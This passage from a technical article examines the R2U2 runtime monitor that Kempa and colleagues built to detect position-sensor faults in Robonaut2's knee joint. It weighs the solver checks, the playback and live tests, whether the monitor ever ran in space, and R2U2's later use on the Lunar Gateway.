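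All 14 formulas can share the encoder test and its negation. Each also keeps six observers of its own, which gives 14 × 6 + 2 = 86 queues, the reported number. The count matches only if the APS2 formulas test APS2's own region both times. The printed versions test APS1's region in the second half, so they could share more observers with the APS1 formulas, and the total would fall to 65. The team therefore probably compiled the correct formula and misprinted it.

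The "or" in the first version, however, may have been in the file that the team compiled to measure the size, and not just in the printed table. At the time, R2U2 had to build "or" from three "nots" and an "and", and its compiler did not yet remove double negations. The printed formulas therefore need 14 queues before sharing and 11 after, which matches the reported figures. With "and" in place of "or", they would need 11 and 8. This does not affect the revised formulas, which do not use "or".

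### Checking the formulas with a solver

Before playing the recorded faults through the real hardware, the team checked the revised formulas with a solver, a program that searches for a sequence of true and false values that satisfies a formula. The solver proved that none of the formulas was always true. An always-true formula would report a fault at every timestep, whatever the sensors did.

Kempa and colleagues add that the formulas could be false, which restates the same result. They do not mention separately checking whether each formula can ever be true. A formula that can't be true would never report a fault. The worked example shows that the APS1 formula can be true.

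These two checks catch formulas that are useless on any machine, but not ones that describe the wrong behaviour. The misprinted APS2 formula would pass both, because some sequences make it true and others make it false. The checks would also have missed the first version's mistaken assumption about the encoder, because a solver has no information about how a real encoder behaves when the knee develops a fault.

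## What did the tests show, and did the monitor ever run in space?

The monitor identified the knee fault in recordings from a robot on the ground. It also ran live on Robonaut2 hardware that NASA had lent to the team. It almost certainly never ran in space, because the flight robot returned to Earth before the team published the work, and the robot never went back.

### Playing back the recorded fault

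In the main test, Kempa and colleagues played recorded fault traces through real hardware with the revised formulas loaded. The monitor detected the fault and gave no false alarms during normal operation.

Kempa and colleagues report this result in a single sentence. The paper's two plots show the fault and the attempted recovery, but their verdicts come from the first version's tests, not the revised formulas. They do not say how many faults they played back, how many hours of normal operation they covered, or whether each APS failed in at least one recording. One fault should make only one of the 12 formulas true, so with a single recording, the other 11 would never have become true.

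The strength of the result depends on these numbers. If a monitor catches one fault out of one, its true success rate could be as low as 5%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Catching ten out of ten would raise that lower limit to 74%. Ten hours without a false positive would be consistent with a true average of one every 3.3 hours.

Those limits are pessimistic because they assume no knowledge of how the fault works. If every APS failure also sends the encoder to about 998 radians, one recording is nearly as informative as ten. But the team learned of that jump from one ground robot, and its recordings can't show that the jump always happens. The same recordings may also have led the team to rewrite the formulas, since Kempa and colleagues mention no others. If so, the playback confirmed that the circuit carries out the formulas correctly but did not test them on a new fault.

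The absence of false positives is limited evidence of the monitor's accuracy, because none of the revised formulas can be true unless the encoder reads more than 100 radians, which it shouldn't do in normal operation. A harder test would be an encoder failure while the limb is moving. If both healthy APSs crossed a boundary just as the encoder's reading jumped, the monitor would report both as faulty.

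Kempa and colleagues do not describe a test with a real load either, although the project's purpose was to distinguish real forces from false ones. If somebody pushed on the knee hard enough to trip the torque limit, the encoder should stay in range and the monitor should report no sensor fault. The formulas imply this, but a test would have been simple to understand and fairly easy to run.

The abstract gives sensor drift as an example of a knee fault, but drift is gradual and the formulas test for a sudden jump. If an APS drifted while the encoder stayed in range, every revised formula would be false. The first version would detect the gap only when it reached 1 radian. If the knee's spring has the same 0.09-radian limit as the arm's, the torque stop would trip long before that.

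Kempa and colleagues do not report the detection delay in seconds. In their worked example, the verdict comes one timestep after the first bad reading, but they do not give the length of a timestep. That length also determines how soon the monitor's 16-bit timestamps run out. At 1,000 steps per second, for example, this would happen after about 66 seconds, and Kempa and colleagues do not explain what happens then.

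The team also didn't compare the monitor with another detector. An obvious alternative would be a small circuit that stores each APS's last reading before the encoder jumps, then flags the one that has changed by more than 1 radian. It would need no regions, so noise at a boundary wouldn't matter. But engineers would have to resynthesize the circuit whenever their understanding of the fault changed, as it did in this project.

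### The live demonstration

A video by Kempa and colleagues shows R2U2 running on the robot, evaluating the joint's state and accepting new formulas without stopping the robot. This is good evidence, which playback alone could not provide, that the monitor can share the chip with a working joint controller and that operators can change what it checks.

The demonstration is weaker evidence about the fault, because the fault is sporadic and Kempa and colleagues do not say that it occurred during the demonstration. They also do not report measurements of the controller's response time with and without the monitor. Their argument that the monitor does not interfere with the controller is based on the design, in which the two run as separate circuits.

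### From a verdict to a repair

The abstract also credits the monitor with "mitigation triggering", which suggests that its output started a corrective action, but the body of the paper does not describe one. During development, the monitor returned its verdicts through a serial debug port. In their list of contributions, the team claim only to have told the faults apart in real time. In the 2019 thesis, Kempa writes more cautiously that the formulas "enable" automated corrective actions.

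The missing step is not trivial, because the joint needs both APSs to measure torque. Subtracting 2.1 radians from the faulty reading would be too imprecise, because the spring can twist by at most 0.09 radians, and an error of 0.05 radians in the correction would look like more than half of that. Software could instead set the faulty sensor to match the healthy one, but this is safe only if the joint carries no load, and the joint can no longer measure its load. Restarting the sensor might work, but in the recorded recovery attempt, the three position sources were still too far apart at the end.

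### Where did the monitor run?

Kempa and colleagues do not identify the robot they borrowed or the one that produced the recordings. Three Robonaut2s, one with legs, were at work in NASA's Houston laboratory when a reporter visited for IEEE Spectrum's *NASA's Robonaut to Return to Space Station With Legs Attached* (2019). Julia Badger, then Robonaut's project manager, said one ground unit could run for eight hours a day and had run for thousands of hours. A unit like that would have suited a long test for false positives if it had legs.

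The dates make operation in orbit very unlikely:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2018 | The crew packs the flight robot |
| May 2018 | The robot reaches its laboratory in Houston |
| 2019 | Kempa's thesis describes adding R2U2 to the joint |
| 2020 | Kempa and colleagues publish their paper |
| 2021 | NASA lends the flight robot to the Smithsonian |

To run the monitor in orbit, NASA would have had to install it before February 2018, on a robot whose computers were failing. But in 2020 Kempa and colleagues still described its use in flight in the future tense, writing that Robonaut2's configuration system "will handle" loading formulas.

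NASA could have added the monitor in Houston, in time for the planned relaunch. Badger told IEEE Spectrum about extensive electrical work on the flight robot, and Rogers lists a new power supply, an upgraded network gateway and newer software, but neither mentions R2U2. It is undocumented whether anyone installed the monitor on the flight robot, which in any case stayed on the ground.

*R2U2 Playground* (Aurandt, Rozier and Jones, 2025) lists Robonaut2 among the systems on which R2U2 has been "successfully deployed on-board". Engineers often use "deploy" to mean installing a program or circuit on its intended machine, and the claim is correct in that sense. But a reader who knows Robonaut2 as the robot on the space station could reasonably think it means that R2U2 ran in space.

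### Did the knee fault occur in orbit?

The fault probably emerged while Robonaut2 was on the space station, but the direct evidence comes from the Iowa State group. Kempa says so both alone and in work with colleagues. The order of events in the joint account supports this, because the group had a description of the fault from Robonaut2's engineers before a robot on the ground developed it.

Commander Swanson attached the legs on 28 August 2014, according to NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2014). On 17 December, the motors had power for the first time since the upgrade, but ground teams could not get the leg movement they had planned, NASA reported that day. The knee fault appears only when the robot arms a parked joint, so this was probably the first time it could have occurred in space. A safety stop caused by an APS would fit the report, but so would many other problems, and NASA did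 not give a cause.

The closest match is from 28 January 2015. NASA reported that a position sensor in the robot's right elbow failed to initialise properly. Ground teams tried repeatedly to clear the fault without success, and the crew put the robot away before completing the planned movements, according to the copy of the report on SpaceRef. The leg joints are based on the arm joints, so the two faults could be related, but NASA did not say whether the elbow sensor gave a wrong angle or no reading at all.

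The power fault that brought the robot home is another possible explanation, because it could have made a working sensor start up badly. Badger says in *Robonaut Returns to Earth for Repairs After Seven Years on Space Station* that the fault was intermittent. Its symptoms also varied. ScienceAlert describes trouble with the legs, followed by failures in the sensors, communications or processors.

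The accounts of the knee fault also differ slightly. In the abstract of the authors' posted copy, the robot freezes "mid-task", but in the body of the paper, the fault occurs only when a parked joint is being armed. The published abstract drops "mid-task", which suggests that the team noticed the inconsistency.

### What the team learned about hardware

Kempa and colleagues recommend considering the chip and the formulas together. They expect block RAM to be the limiting resource for most hardware versions of R2U2, as it was in the knee. Lookup tables are harder to compare between chips because their number of inputs can differ. A table with three inputs stores 8 bits, one for each combination of inputs, and a table with six stores 64. Larger tables can do more, but the transistors, space and power each one needs grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

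One of their plans was to build direct observers for more operators. R2U2 accepted "release", for example, but had to translate it into "until" and several "nots", which took up extra queue space.

A more ambitious plan was to spread the formulas over several FPGAs. This would use free space elsewhere on the robot and let the monitor check conditions that can't be detected from any single joint. For example, a formula could compare the knee's computed torque with the reading from the load cell near the foot's clamp. If the knee's data indicated an enormous force on a leg gripping a handrail but the load cell measured almost none, a sensor fault would be more likely.

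The difficulty would be timing, because the knee formulas already fail if two jumps on one chip appear one timestep apart, and readings from different chips would have to travel over the robot's control bus. From 2021 to 2023, the National Science Foundation funded related research at Iowa State on monitoring at several levels of a system and across groups of systems. The project's summary on CPS-VO describes flight tests with swarms of small aircraft rather than work on a humanoid robot.

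### Is specification the bottleneck?

Rozier argued in a 2016 paper that specification is the biggest bottleneck in formal methods and autonomy. Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier repeat the point in *Improving Usability and Trust in Real-Time Verification* and apply it to models as well as requirements, since building a model accurate enough to be useful takes significant effort.

The knee project only partly fits this view. The first obstacle was the chip, which couldn't run any formula until the team redesigned R2U2. But once the monitor fitted, the serious mistake was a wrong assumption about the encoder in the specification, and a faster monitor or a better proof would have produced the same wrong answer.

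In *Multi-Platform, Multi-Architecture Runtime Verification of Autonomous Space Systems*, her summary of the NASA-funded project behind R2U2, Rozier argues that autonomous systems can govern themselves effectively only if they can reliably sense their own faults. Robonaut2, for example, could not tell why it had stopped.

The reason for an action can also matter to a regulator. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, including Rozier, 2020) compares a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds to avoid an accident. The knee's false alarm resembles the first case, since the controller responded correctly to a wrong value. A record of the monitor's verdicts could help an investigator recognise this.

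Certification requires more than such a record. Fisher and colleagues define it as an independent body's decision that a system complies with regulations, and consider it a legal rather than a scientific assessment. They add that engineers cannot yet turn written standards into formal specifications that tools can check, and that most standards contain little about autonomy. NASA could certify R2U2's circuit once, but because the formulas can be replaced, someone would still have to decide whether each new one was safe to act on.

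### Later uses of R2U2

NASA chose R2U2 for the Vehicle System Manager of the Lunar Gateway, its project for a space station in orbit around the Moon. The Vehicle System Manager is software for running the station with little human help. Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier write that the choice followed a survey of available tools. They cite R2U2's flight-certifiable design, its record on other safety-critical systems, and its open-source C code, which works with NASA's flight software. The team also wanted a monitor independent of the software it checked.

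NASA's *Robonaut 2 on display at NASM* (2024) identifies Badger, Robonaut2's former project manager, as Gateway's autonomy and vehicle systems manager. In 2019, she told IEEE Spectrum that Gateway would need robots to do the work when nobody was aboard. The people involved knew of the knee project, but this doesn't prove that it determined NASA's choice.

Gateway's engineers write requirements as assume-guarantee contracts, which state what must be true whenever a certain condition holds. For example, if a shared resource is active, exactly one task must be using it. In ordinary logic, this rule counts as true whenever the resource is inactive, so a rule that was never tested can look like one that passed. R2U2 therefore gained a third result, "inactive".

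NASA's needs also led to more thorough testing. By 2022, the C version had 66 unit tests, which ran 98.1% of its executable lines. Other tests compared its output with a simpler program's on more than 2,000 combinations of formulas and inputs. Such tests can still miss an error hidden by spare memory, like the queue fault in version 3.0.

A 2022 paper by Aurandt, Jones and Rozier is about using R2U2's verdicts to trigger fault recovery without waiting for an operator, a step the knee paper doesn't describe. Their work was on CySat-I, a small satellite built at Iowa State.

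The group's most recent tool, the R2U2 Playground, is a website for the people who write the formulas. Aurandt, Rozier and Jones built it because a monitor's usefulness is "highly sensitive" to its configuration and because newcomers find monitoring tools hard to learn. A user enters formulas and a table of input values, then steps forwards or backwards through time to see the verdicts on a timeline. Another view shows the tree of observers, with or without sharing.

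The Playground could have exposed the "or" in place of "and" in the first APS2 formula, because the timeline would have shown a fault at every step with normal readings. The Playground would not have revealed the mistake about the encoder unless the user had thought to enter a reading of 998 radians.
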